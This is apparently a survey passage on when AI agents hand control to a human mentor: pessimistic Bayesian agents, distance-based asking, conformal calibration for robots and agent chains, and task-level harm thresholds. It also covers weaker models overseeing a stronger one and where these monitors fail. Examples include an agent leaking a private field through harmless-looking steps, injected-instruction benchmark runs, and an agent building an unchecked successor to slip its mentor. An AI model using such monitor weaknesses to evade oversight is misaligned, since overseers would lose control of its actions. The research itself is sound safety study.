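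An agent cannot learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, but a mentor can supply it by choosing the action when asked.

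### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent to avoid catastrophes that nobody has thought to define. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model is a full hypothesis about what follows from any history of actions and observations, and has a weight that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. At every step, the agent does the following.

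1. It takes the models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β.
2. It computes the expected future reward of each plan in the worst of these models, and picks the plan with the best worst case.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes the reward from letting that mentor act in that world.
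4. It defers if the mentor's reward beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case of every plan is zero.

The parameter β controls how much the agent can ignore. At 0.95, the agent disregards models with less than 5% of the total weight between them. A higher β makes it consider less likely models, including some in which an untried action leads to disaster. β is a share of the agent's beliefs, so it does not directly measure how often the agent errs.

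The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, we can define a "doom model" that matches the true world until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E occurs, this model predicts as well as the true model, so no observation can lower its weight relative to the true model's. While the doom model remains among those the agent considers, any action that triggers E has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent chooses another action or defers.

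The doom model can drop out only if its weight falls to 1 − β or below. The weight of the true model falls to a fraction 1/c of its starting value with probability at most 1/c, by the same kind of inequality that let the gamblers in Conformal Selective Acting check their stakes at any time. Writing w for the doom model's starting weight, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

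(1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The theorem covers events that the designers cannot describe, but they cannot compute w for such an event. No single β covers every event, because the weights of infinitely many doom models must become arbitrarily small. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which in practice could greatly increase the weight of the true world.

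The theorem assumes that the true world is on the agent's list and that its rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It also assumes that checking whether E has occurred is easy enough for the listed models to do. Concluding that E never happens also requires trusting the mentor not to cause it. The mentor does not need to recognize danger in someone else's plan, because the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's proposal. A clerk who would never empty the firm's account can serve as the mentor, even if that clerk would miss the warning signs in a long series of small changes to supplier records.

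The guarantee covers only who takes the last step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to favour heads, whatever the value of β. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. E would probably never occur if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it is certain to occur eventually. This and the safety theorem imply that, when β is close enough to 1, one of the mentor's own tosses usually completes E after the agent's choices have led up to it. A catastrophe that builds up gradually could happen in the same way.

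The agent also takes far too much computation to run unless its list of models is very simple. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a related kind of pessimism to imitation, where a system may depart only to a limited extent from a learned model of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator allows strange actions that it cannot confidently rule out. In the pessimistic version, which the paper sums up as "Don't do anything I might never do", the system can decline to choose an action.

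### A fixed threshold on predicted value

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace the worst-case calculation with a simple deference threshold. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent follows the plan with the highest predicted value, averaged over all its models, and hands control to a mentor whenever that value is −1 or lower. It also hands over control at random times so that it can learn from the mentor.

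Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to a disaster that starts now and gives a reward of −L forever. The predicted value is then at most 1 − (L + 1) × p, so the agent defers whenever

p ≥ 2/(L + 1).

A 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to make the agent defer when L is 999, and a one-in-a-million chance is enough when L is about two million. As in Chow's rule, a larger possible loss means a stricter threshold. But the agent gets p from its models of the world, not from a record of past errors. Those models include every computable world, with less weight on those that take longer programs to describe, and some of these worlds turn disastrous as soon as something new happens.

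Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event E before a mentor has if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize E and C is a constant. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one has no failure probability, and the bound doesn't depend on how complex the true world is. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L, so 20 extra bits multiply it by about a million. The proof shows that C exists but doesn't give its value, so an operator cannot calculate the right L for a given catastrophe.

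The protection fades gradually as precedents accumulate. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × log²(n + 1), with logarithms to base 2, exceeds L/2^(K + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E must have happened at least 36 times before the agent can cause it.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The threshold blocks harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and a mentor who takes over has to work with whatever situation earlier actions have created. The agent might also build a successor without the threshold, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop it.

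### Similar cases and the limits of asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian models because they are hard to compute. Their agent represents each case by n measured features and can compute the distance between cases. It never observes the risk of an action and learns only what the mentor does when asked.

They assume that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Suppose the mentor would take action a in the present case and action b in an earlier one. Then, in the present case,

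|chance of avoiding catastrophe with a − chance with b| ≤ λ × distance between the cases,

where λ is a constant that the agent need not know. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would have to be far apart in the agent's representation.

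Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if its share of queries goes to zero as runs get longer. In the worst case, the mentor survives with certainty, while the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This holds even if the cases are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows all of them in advance.

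The proof divides the range into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies from section to section, so the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent may ask the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds, with 10,000 sections. The agent then never asks in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over about 450,000 wrong guesses, however, the chance of survival falls to roughly 1 in 77,000.

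More queries help in this world, but the worst case for an agent with more queries is a world with narrower sections. With 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, the agent survives the million rounds about a third of the time. Its chances get worse in longer runs if the share of queries keeps falling.

### Asking because a case is unfamiliar

Regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. If each policy in the class approves payments up to its own limit, the VC dimension is 1, because no such policy approves £500 while refusing £100. Barber and colleagues used the same kind of measure for collections of groups.

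A finite VC dimension suffices if the cases are not too concentrated, so that nobody can choose each one exactly. For fully adversarial cases, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who hears the right answer after every guess. Payment limits on a continuous scale fail this stricter condition, because an adversary could keep picking the middle of the range in which the clerk's limit could still lie and force a new mistake each time.

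The algorithm works as follows.

1. Approximate the class by a finite list of policies, and give them equal weights.
2. In each round, with a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees.
3. Pick a policy, usually at random according to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar stored case in which the mentor took that same action.
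5. If its distance exceeds a threshold, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store the case. Otherwise take the proposed action.

The fourth step compares the action as well as the case. If the office agent proposes to pay an invoice, it has permission to act only if the clerk paid a similar one. A similar invoice that the clerk refused is not enough.

In the proof, the weights limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance threshold ensures that each difference lowers the agent's chance of survival by at most λ times the threshold. With 50 differences, a λ of 1 and a threshold of 0.001, the agent's chance of survival is at most five percentage points below the mentor's. The threshold is calculated from the number of rounds and features, without a calibration set.

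The table shows how the paper's threshold and bounds scale for a million rounds. It leaves out logarithms and all constants, including λ and the complexity of the class, so the last two columns are not forecasts.

| Measured features | Ask if the nearest match is farther than | Scale of queries | Scale of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

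With ten features, a run must be about two million times as long to halve the regret bound. An email has far more than ten features, so the theorem proves that safe learning is possible but does not make it practical for the office.

The bound is smaller for longer runs because an agent that expects a longer run uses a stricter threshold from the start, not because the chance that it has caused a catastrophe falls during the run. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so the mentor's own mistakes limit it, as they did in Chow's rule. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe.

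### Agents that also seek reward

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes. The algorithm again queries the mentor when the nearest relevant case is too far away. With two features and a million rounds, its choice of threshold lowers the scale of the number of queries from 250,000 to 100,000 but raises the scale of regret from 0.06 to 0.10.

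Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected reward lost relative to the mentor over T rounds is at most T + 1 times a bound on the agent's total extra risk. The multiplier is this large because one wrong step can leave the agent earning nothing for the rest of the run. If each of 10,000 rounds can earn one point, an extra risk of 1% can mean losing about 100 points. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero only if the total extra risk does too. An agent with a low average risk per round could still lose almost all of its reward.

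In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or abstain. If it abstains, it earns no reward and learns nothing. If it acts, it can earn at most one point but lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in one familiar case, and the policy's reward changes by at most λ per unit of distance from that case. Following the policy at a distance of 5 therefore loses less than 5λ.

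Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that distance is 9.2. Within it, the algorithm divides the cases into small regions and acts in each until the results show that acting there is harmful. The threshold caps each loss, but the agent must suffer some losses to learn. The cap rises with the length of the run, because a longer run can absorb a larger loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, a long enough run can make up for any error.

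Two impossibility results show the limits of this approach. If the average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every case lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because acting might be right every time, or the first attempt might lose more than all the later rounds could recover.

### Unfamiliarity compared with a calibrated score

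The office's calibrated threshold did not change when the office took over its competitor. An agent that measures how far each new case is from earlier ones would ask about the competitor's suppliers from the first invoice, if those suppliers look different from the firm's own. This approach does not require the cases to be exchangeable, and under the stricter learning condition an adversary may even choose them.

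In return, the operator must accept assumptions about the mentor's policy and about which cases count as similar. The forged invoice from the first section looks genuine, so it lies close to invoices that the clerk has paid, and local generalization fails. A representation that placed it far from them would already have to separate forgeries from real invoices. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that without an assumption like local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

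The two kinds of guarantee also differ in what an operator can compute. Calibration gives the office a threshold for a stated error rate, though very low rates require very large calibration sets. The bounds on catastrophe depend on constants that the office doesn't know, so it can't work out which distance gives a 99% chance of surviving the year. An operator could use distance as the uncertainty score and calibrate a threshold on it, but the guarantee would again be about the average error rate.

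All the distance-based results assume that the agent measures similarity perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and building one remains a major open problem. The paper also describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. Researchers have begun to study when to ask in less idealized settings. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) analyses language-model classifiers that either call a costly expert or guess without feedback. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for agents that train without an expert and must then decide when to hand over control to one in changed environments.

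*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player should reach a coin. The agents had learned a substitute goal that matched the real one in training but not afterwards. Asking for help consistently improved their results. But the methods that relied on an agent's internal state detected the problem and requested help only after mistakes had happened, apparently because that state did not represent the coin at all. A late request can still be useful in a game, but it would not help after an irreversible payment.

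## From one decision to a whole task (2023 onward)

Tasks with several steps raise problems that single decisions don't. A request for help can come too late, and small risks add up, as they did for catastrophes. At a 1% risk per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent steps is 63%. To keep the risk for the whole task within 5%, an operator can divide the 5% equally among the 100 steps, which allows 0.05% for each. By the certifiability floor, a 0.05% limit requires at least 1,999 calibration cases without an error.

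| Steps in the task | Chance of an error at 1% per step | Limit per step for a 5% task limit | Calibration cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.005% | 19,999 |

The second column assumes that steps are independent, which is rarely true in practice. A 1% error rate over 100 steps means an average of one error per task. If every task has exactly one error, all tasks go wrong. If the errors are instead concentrated in tasks where every step is wrong, only 1% of tasks go wrong. Lin and colleagues also show with a counterexample that an agent's stated confidence can be right at every step without being right for the whole task.

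### A robot that asks when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

1. A language model proposes four different next actions, A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
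2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a cut-off, which conformal prediction sets from past scenarios.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or halts the robot if the right one is missing.

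The letters matter because a language model gives long sentences a low probability merely for having more words. Comparing single letters removes that bias.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set, so it succeeds at least as often as the set contains the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 past scenarios and required 99% confidence in the resulting threshold. For a 15% failure limit, this means calibrating to a miss rate of about 11%.

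### One calibration case per task

This argument does not hold for a sequence of steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole past task as one calibration case. Its score is the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step, so a task with confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 in the right options has a score of 0.4. With 99 past tasks and a 10% limit, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. A new task's score falls below this cut-off with a probability of at most 10%.

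A new task's lowest confidence isn't available in advance, but the robot can still apply the same cut-off at each step, because the lowest confidence reaches the cut-off exactly when the confidence at every step does.

The calibration tasks show only what the robot sees after a series of right actions. A new task stays comparable to them as long as every set contains the right option, because the robot then takes the right action, alone or with help. The first time a set omits the right option, the task already counts as a failure, so later steps don't affect the guarantee, even if they look unlike anything in the calibration set.

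Counting tasks also reduces the minimum number of past examples needed for a 5% limit, from 1,999 separate steps to 19 tasks. For tasks of 100 steps, the amount of reviewing is about the same, since 19 tasks contain 1,900 steps. But the operator gains a guarantee that holds no matter how the steps depend on each other, and several errors in one task count only once.

### How often the robot had to ask

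Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. One sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, with information about only some of those tastes. The other worked in an office kitchen and made one decision per task. The comparison method adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold so that the method produced the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

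| Test and method | Right plans | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting, fixed total | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

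The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot recognizes the objects and can carry out its decisions, and both assumptions sometimes failed.

The sorting robot asked for help in 46 of its 50 tasks. Its 25% failure limit covers all tasks together, so all four unaided tasks could have failed without exceeding it. This gap between marginal and selective risk grows with the length of the task, because few long tasks finish without a question. If the office agent defers on 20% of its proposals, and the proposals are independent, only 11% of ten-step tasks will run uninterrupted.

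With a weaker model, the robot needs more human help but doesn't fail more often. When GPT-3.5 replaced PaLM 2 in the kitchen scenarios, the share of correct plans was still 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), a symbolic planner first splits a mission into small tasks, which are easier for the language model to get right. With two Llama models, the robot completed 97.2% and 98.1% of its missions, and KnowNo needed far more help with the same calibration data. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots doing simulated housework. The robots asked for help more often as the required success rate rose. *Introspective Planning*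 (2024) compares the same planner with and without a conformal guarantee. With the guarantee, the planner was more conservative and performed noticeably worse.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the lowest-score method outside robotics, to chains of language programs. In one such chain, the first program finds names in a text, the next identifies the people and another classifies them. When six stages were calibrated separately, all six sets contained the right answer in only 53% of cases, which is what six independent stages at 90% each would give. Calibrating on the worst stage of each case restores the guarantee for the whole chain.

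### When the stages cannot share a calibration set

Kotte's method needs scores from every stage on the same cases. An office that buys its invoice reader from one company and its payment checker from another may get only a certified error rate for each. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, asks what such separate certificates imply for the whole chain.

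The basic answer is the union bound. If the K stages have error rates of at most α₁ to α_K, then

chance of at least one error ≤ α₁ + … + α_K.

This holds for any pattern of dependence, which is why dividing 5% among 100 steps is safe. A better bound is available if each stage's limit holds *given that all earlier stages succeeded*. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then at least

(1 − α₁) × … × (1 − α_K),

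by the same multiplication that gave the chance of surviving many rounds without a catastrophe. For 100 steps at 1% each, the union bound allows a failure rate of 100% and so says nothing, while the product limits it to 63%. The figure at the start of this section therefore needs no independence, only the stronger guarantee for each step. Ordinary conformal calibration doesn't supply that guarantee. It limits a stage's average error over all cases, and the rate among tasks that have gone well so far could be higher.

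### Why pairs of stages are not enough

For two stages, the exact failure rate is the sum of their error rates minus the rate at which both fail. In Li's example, each stage fails 5% of the time and the correlation between their errors is about 0.3. The chain fails in 8.3% of cases, compared with 9.75% if the stages were independent and 10% under the union bound. The correlation lowers the chain's failure rate because more of the errors fall in the same cases. But if the second stage is there to catch the first one's errors, the correlation raises the failure rate, since both stages miss in 1.7% of cases instead of the 0.25% expected if they were independent.

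Longer chains can't be treated the same way, by subtracting the overlap of every pair. Li shows this with two chains of three stages. In both, each stage fails half the time, and any two stages fail together 27% of the time.

| | No stage fails | One fails | Two fail | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chain | 27% | 0% | 69% | 4% | 73% |
| Second chain | 4% | 69% | 0% | 27% | 96% |

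No amount of data on single stages and pairs can distinguish these chains. Subtracting all three overlaps from the sum of 150% gives 69%, which is too low for either chain. Subtracting only two gives 96%, which is a valid ceiling for every chain with these figures. In general, we can subtract the overlaps along any set of links that joins all the stages without forming a loop.

Li also separates the error rate of a chain from its escalation rate, the share of cases in which some stage hands over to a person. Either rate can be high while the other is low, so the clerk can't predict the workload from a certified limit on errors.

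### Intrusion detection in two stages

Li tested a two-stage chain for monitoring network traffic. The first stage sorts traffic into normal activity and four kinds of attack, and the second names the variant of the attack. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters handled both stages on two datasets. The error limit was 10% for the whole chain, split into 5% per stage. On average, the label sets from both stages contained the right label in 92.7% of cases. The worst of the 12 combinations of model and dataset reached 89.4%, slightly below the 90% target. This is compatible with the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets.

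The errors of the two stages were almost unrelated on one dataset and strongly related on the other, with average correlations of 0.01 and 0.58. To find out why, Li had different models do the two stages. On the second dataset the correlation was 0.51 both with one model and with two, so some traffic was simply hard for all of them. An office that hires a second model to check the first may find the same. (In an earlier version of the experiment the correlation averaged 0.78 because the second stage merely renamed the first one's categories, an error that Li reports and corrects.)

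Related errors make the chain safer than the union bound suggests, but proving this takes many reviewed cases. With 109 to 397 reviewed cases per combination, directly counting failures gave a certified limit of 12.4% on average, higher than the 10% that the union bound gives without any review. With 1,376 to 3,500 cases, the certified limit fell to 8.6%. Combining separate limits for the two stages and their overlap gave 9.9%, so an operator who sees only one stage at a time loses nearly all of the gain.

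Li then took first-stage models calibrated on one dataset and ran them on traffic from the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 sets contained the right category, even though some models had it as their top guess in up to 78% of cases. Calibration had set the cut-off using traffic on which the models were almost certain, and their confidence in the right category never reached it on unfamiliar traffic. In one test the cut-off was 98.8%, and the model's highest confidence in any right category was 86.6%.

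This failure is easier to notice than the one in the office after the takeover, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. A system that sends a case to an analyst unless exactly one option remains would have sent nearly all of them. The sets that were not empty are more worrying, because in the test where the top guess was right only 0.6% of the time, they made up about 4% of the total and all of them contained only wrong answers. Li could not test the second stage this way because the two datasets have different attack variants.

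### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Each stage in Li's chain has its own right answer, but an agent's steps often don't. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organization. A reviewer who marks these steps one by one may find nothing wrong, because each is an ordinary action, but together they leak the field.

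Marking the email as harmful is not enough if the operator limits the rate of harmful steps. If every 100-step task ends in a leak, only 1% of the steps are harmful, so a 1% limit on harmful steps would allow a leak in every task.

The solution is again to treat each whole task as one calibration case. Yu and colleagues list the kinds of harm in advance and replay recorded tasks at each possible threshold. The agent stops and hands over the task at the first proposed action whose uncertainty score exceeds the threshold. The loss is 1 if any listed harm had happened by then and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only make the agent stop earlier, so it never increases the loss, and the conformal risk control rule applies unchanged. The rule limits the expected share of tasks with harm, regardless of how the steps within a task depend on one another.

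How useful the agent remains depends on what information the score uses. Suppose a fifth of the emails at some point in a task are leaks, and the scoring program can't distinguish them from the rest. To keep leaks to 5% of tasks, it can let through at most a quarter of them, so it must also stop three quarters of the harmless emails. G-CARB therefore scores each proposal together with earlier steps linked to it, for example because the same text or file appears in both. It leaves out unrelated steps, which could raise the score for no good reason.

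Yu and colleagues replayed 984 recorded tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark with injected instructions, for each of two open models with 14 billion parameters. Without a threshold, 13.3% of the tasks for Qwen2.5 and 22.5% for Qwen3 involved a listed harm. With a threshold calibrated to limit the rate of harmful steps to 5%, that rate was 2.7% for Qwen2.5 and 3.4% for Qwen3. However, the share of tasks involving harm stayed at 13.3% for Qwen2.5 and fell to 15.4% for Qwen3.

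With a 5% limit on the share of whole tasks with harm, G-CARB reduced that share to 3.5% and 4.1%. But the Qwen2.5 agent completed only about 17% of its tasks before a handover, down from 43.6%, and the Qwen3 agent was stopped in about 99% of tasks and completed almost none. Tracing the links between steps had no visible benefit here, since picking the same number of earlier steps at random worked as well.

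The links did matter in tasks that the researchers built to test them, with 80 leaks and 240 harmless lookalikes. Every method stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the lookalikes, whereas scoring the full history stopped a third and scoring the current action alone stopped two thirds. But when the researchers removed both kinds of evidence for a link, the recorded source and the matching text, the same threshold stopped no leaks. It could also miss leaks if an agent paraphrases the private field. Nobody has checked the list of harms against human judgement.

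### How early a failing task can be recognized

A threshold on a running task is most useful if the uncertainty score rises before the damage is done. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters stated their confidence at every step. The researchers measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a failed task gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, where chance is 0.5.

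At the end of the task, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and the four signals based on token probabilities all had AUROCs of 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals did not help. The agents were also far too confident. Their confidence averaged 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

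Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one point where the agent abandoned its line of search, and the average run had 8.5 such points. An agent's confidence in a search it is about to abandon is a poor guide to its final answer. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

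Suppose an operator stops every task in which the agent's confidence is below 80% at the halfway point. This catches 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the stopped tasks would have failed, slightly more than the 62% failure rate across all tasks. The same cut-off at the end catches 46% of the failures, and 95% of the tasks it flags are failures. Letting the agent finish and restarting it when its final confidence was low also produced more right answers than making it reconsider along the way, for a similar number of steps.

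A web search changes nothing, so it is easy to restart, but a payment agent that looks back on its task with low confidence has already made the payment. Some evidence suggests that agents whose actions change things give earlier warnings. On programming tasks, where actions alter files and the agents changed direction less often, the halfway AUROC of three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. That is better than 0.60 but still a poor basis for a strict threshold. Lin and colleagues add that an operator needs to know during a task whether stepping in now would change the outcome. A forecast of failure is not quite enough for this, because an agent that is about to correct itself needs no help.

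Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, look for better signals than confidence. They argue that a few bad moments ruin most failed conversations, even when the model is sure of every word. For each step, TRACER computes four signals:

- how improbable the model found its own content words;
- how closely a message repeats an earlier one;
- how badly a tool's result fits the action that produced it;
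- how badly the user's reply fits the agent's last message.

The step's score is the largest of the four after weighting. The task's score combines the worst step's score with the average of the worst few, because an average over all steps could hide one disastrous step among many good ones.

On simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, TRACER distinguished failed tasks from successful ones better than four other methods did for all three models tested, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.81. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised an alarm within the first fifth of the conversation in 68% of the failed airline tasks and 97% of the failed tasks in each of the other two settings.

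Those percentages count only failed tasks, so an alarm that goes off in every conversation would reach 100%. For the shop, where TRACER caught 97% of failures early, its AUROC over whole conversations was 0.67, which suggests many false alarms. Tayebati and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of failure, but it depends on a constant that links the score to the real risk at each step, and an operator cannot know that constant. Calibrating a threshold on whole tasks, as Yu and colleagues do, would avoid this problem, but it would lead to more handovers if the early scores rank tasks badly.

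## Choosing an operating point for an agent (2010 onward)

Calibration finds a threshold for a given risk target, on single steps or on whole tasks, but someone still has to choose the target. The choice is easier when one plot shows all the available combinations of harm and usefulness. For classifiers, this plot is the risk–coverage curve, which Geifman and El-Yaniv credit to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper and treat as a complete profile of a classifier's performance.

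Coverage is a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. An agent may act on 95% of its steps and still finish no tasks, if the remaining 5% include an essential step in every task. It can also respond to doubt without deferring, for example by choosing a safer action. Researchers therefore plot harm against tasks completed or reward earned, and some add needless interruptions as a third measure. The settings that no other setting beats on both safety and usefulness form the safety–usefulness front.

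### Reading a front

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the office, a threshold of 0.30 gives 80% coverage and a selective risk of 1.0%, while 0.02 gives 10% coverage and 1.2%. On these two measures 0.30 dominates, so there is no reason to use 0.02. But 0.02 has the lower marginal risk (0.12% against 0.8%), so whether a setting is on the Pareto front depends on which measures are compared.

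An operator can also choose randomly between two settings for each proposal, with fixed probabilities. Coverage and marginal risk then become weighted averages, so the mixtures lie on a straight line between the two settings' points. Mixing "always act" and "always defer" in a ratio of four to one gives 80% coverage and 240 wrong actions. The threshold of 0.30 has the same coverage but only 80 wrong actions, so using the score avoids 160 of them. Selective risk does not average this way, because the setting that acts more often gets more weight.

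Methods should be compared at equal risk, since almost any method looks more useful when it takes more risk. Overman and Bayati did this with two versions of a simulated agent crossing a grid of animals whose numbers changed with the seasons. The version with a fixed weight on caution disturbed animals on 22.5% of its steps and earned a reward of 62, while the version that adjusted the weight after each outcome disturbed them on 22.9% and earned 70.

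### Weaker models overseeing a stronger one

The adjusting version is an example of Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati published in May 2026. The agent gives each possible action a utility, and one action serves as a cautious baseline. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score the same actions. The method adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline, then picks the action with the highest value of

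utility − λ × total difference.

The weight λ is the caution level. The feedback rule of conformal decision theory raises it after violations and lowers it otherwise. When λ is zero, the overseers have no influence, and when it is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action. The overseers don't have to agree on what is right. But the penalty counts differences from the baseline in both directions, so it also applies to an action that all the overseers consider better.

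The main test used two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games in which players can often do better by behaving badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated about five actions per step. Five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations across 13 kinds, such as stealing and betrayal. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

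| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations exceeded the 5% target in both games, which the guarantee allows because its slack is still large after 100 steps. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target led to fewer violations and a higher reward than playing without oversight, though the difference in reward was well within the variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth.

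A useful comparison is to choose at random, before each game, between the baseline and no oversight. At the violation rates in the 5% row, random choice would earn about 40 in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, no worse than the method, but only 288 in *Pendragon Rising*, where the method earned 316. At the 15% target, the method did better than random choice in both games.

Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the violations, so the baseline's 0% is true by construction, and the whole table omits any violation that Sonnet did not detect. The rule for the games also sets no floor for λ. After a quiet period, λ can turn negative, which gives the agent a bonus for departing from the baseline.

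### The exchange rate in a coding test

Overman and Bayati also ran a coding test. The last column below compares each row with the one above it.

| Setting | Violations | Tasks solved | Extra violations per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious baseline | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 2.2 |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 4.7 |
| Unconstrained | 55% | 29.0% | 3.3 |

The method hit both targets almost exactly, but each additional solved task came with more than two additional violations. An operator who thinks one violation outweighs one solved task is better off keeping the cautious baseline.

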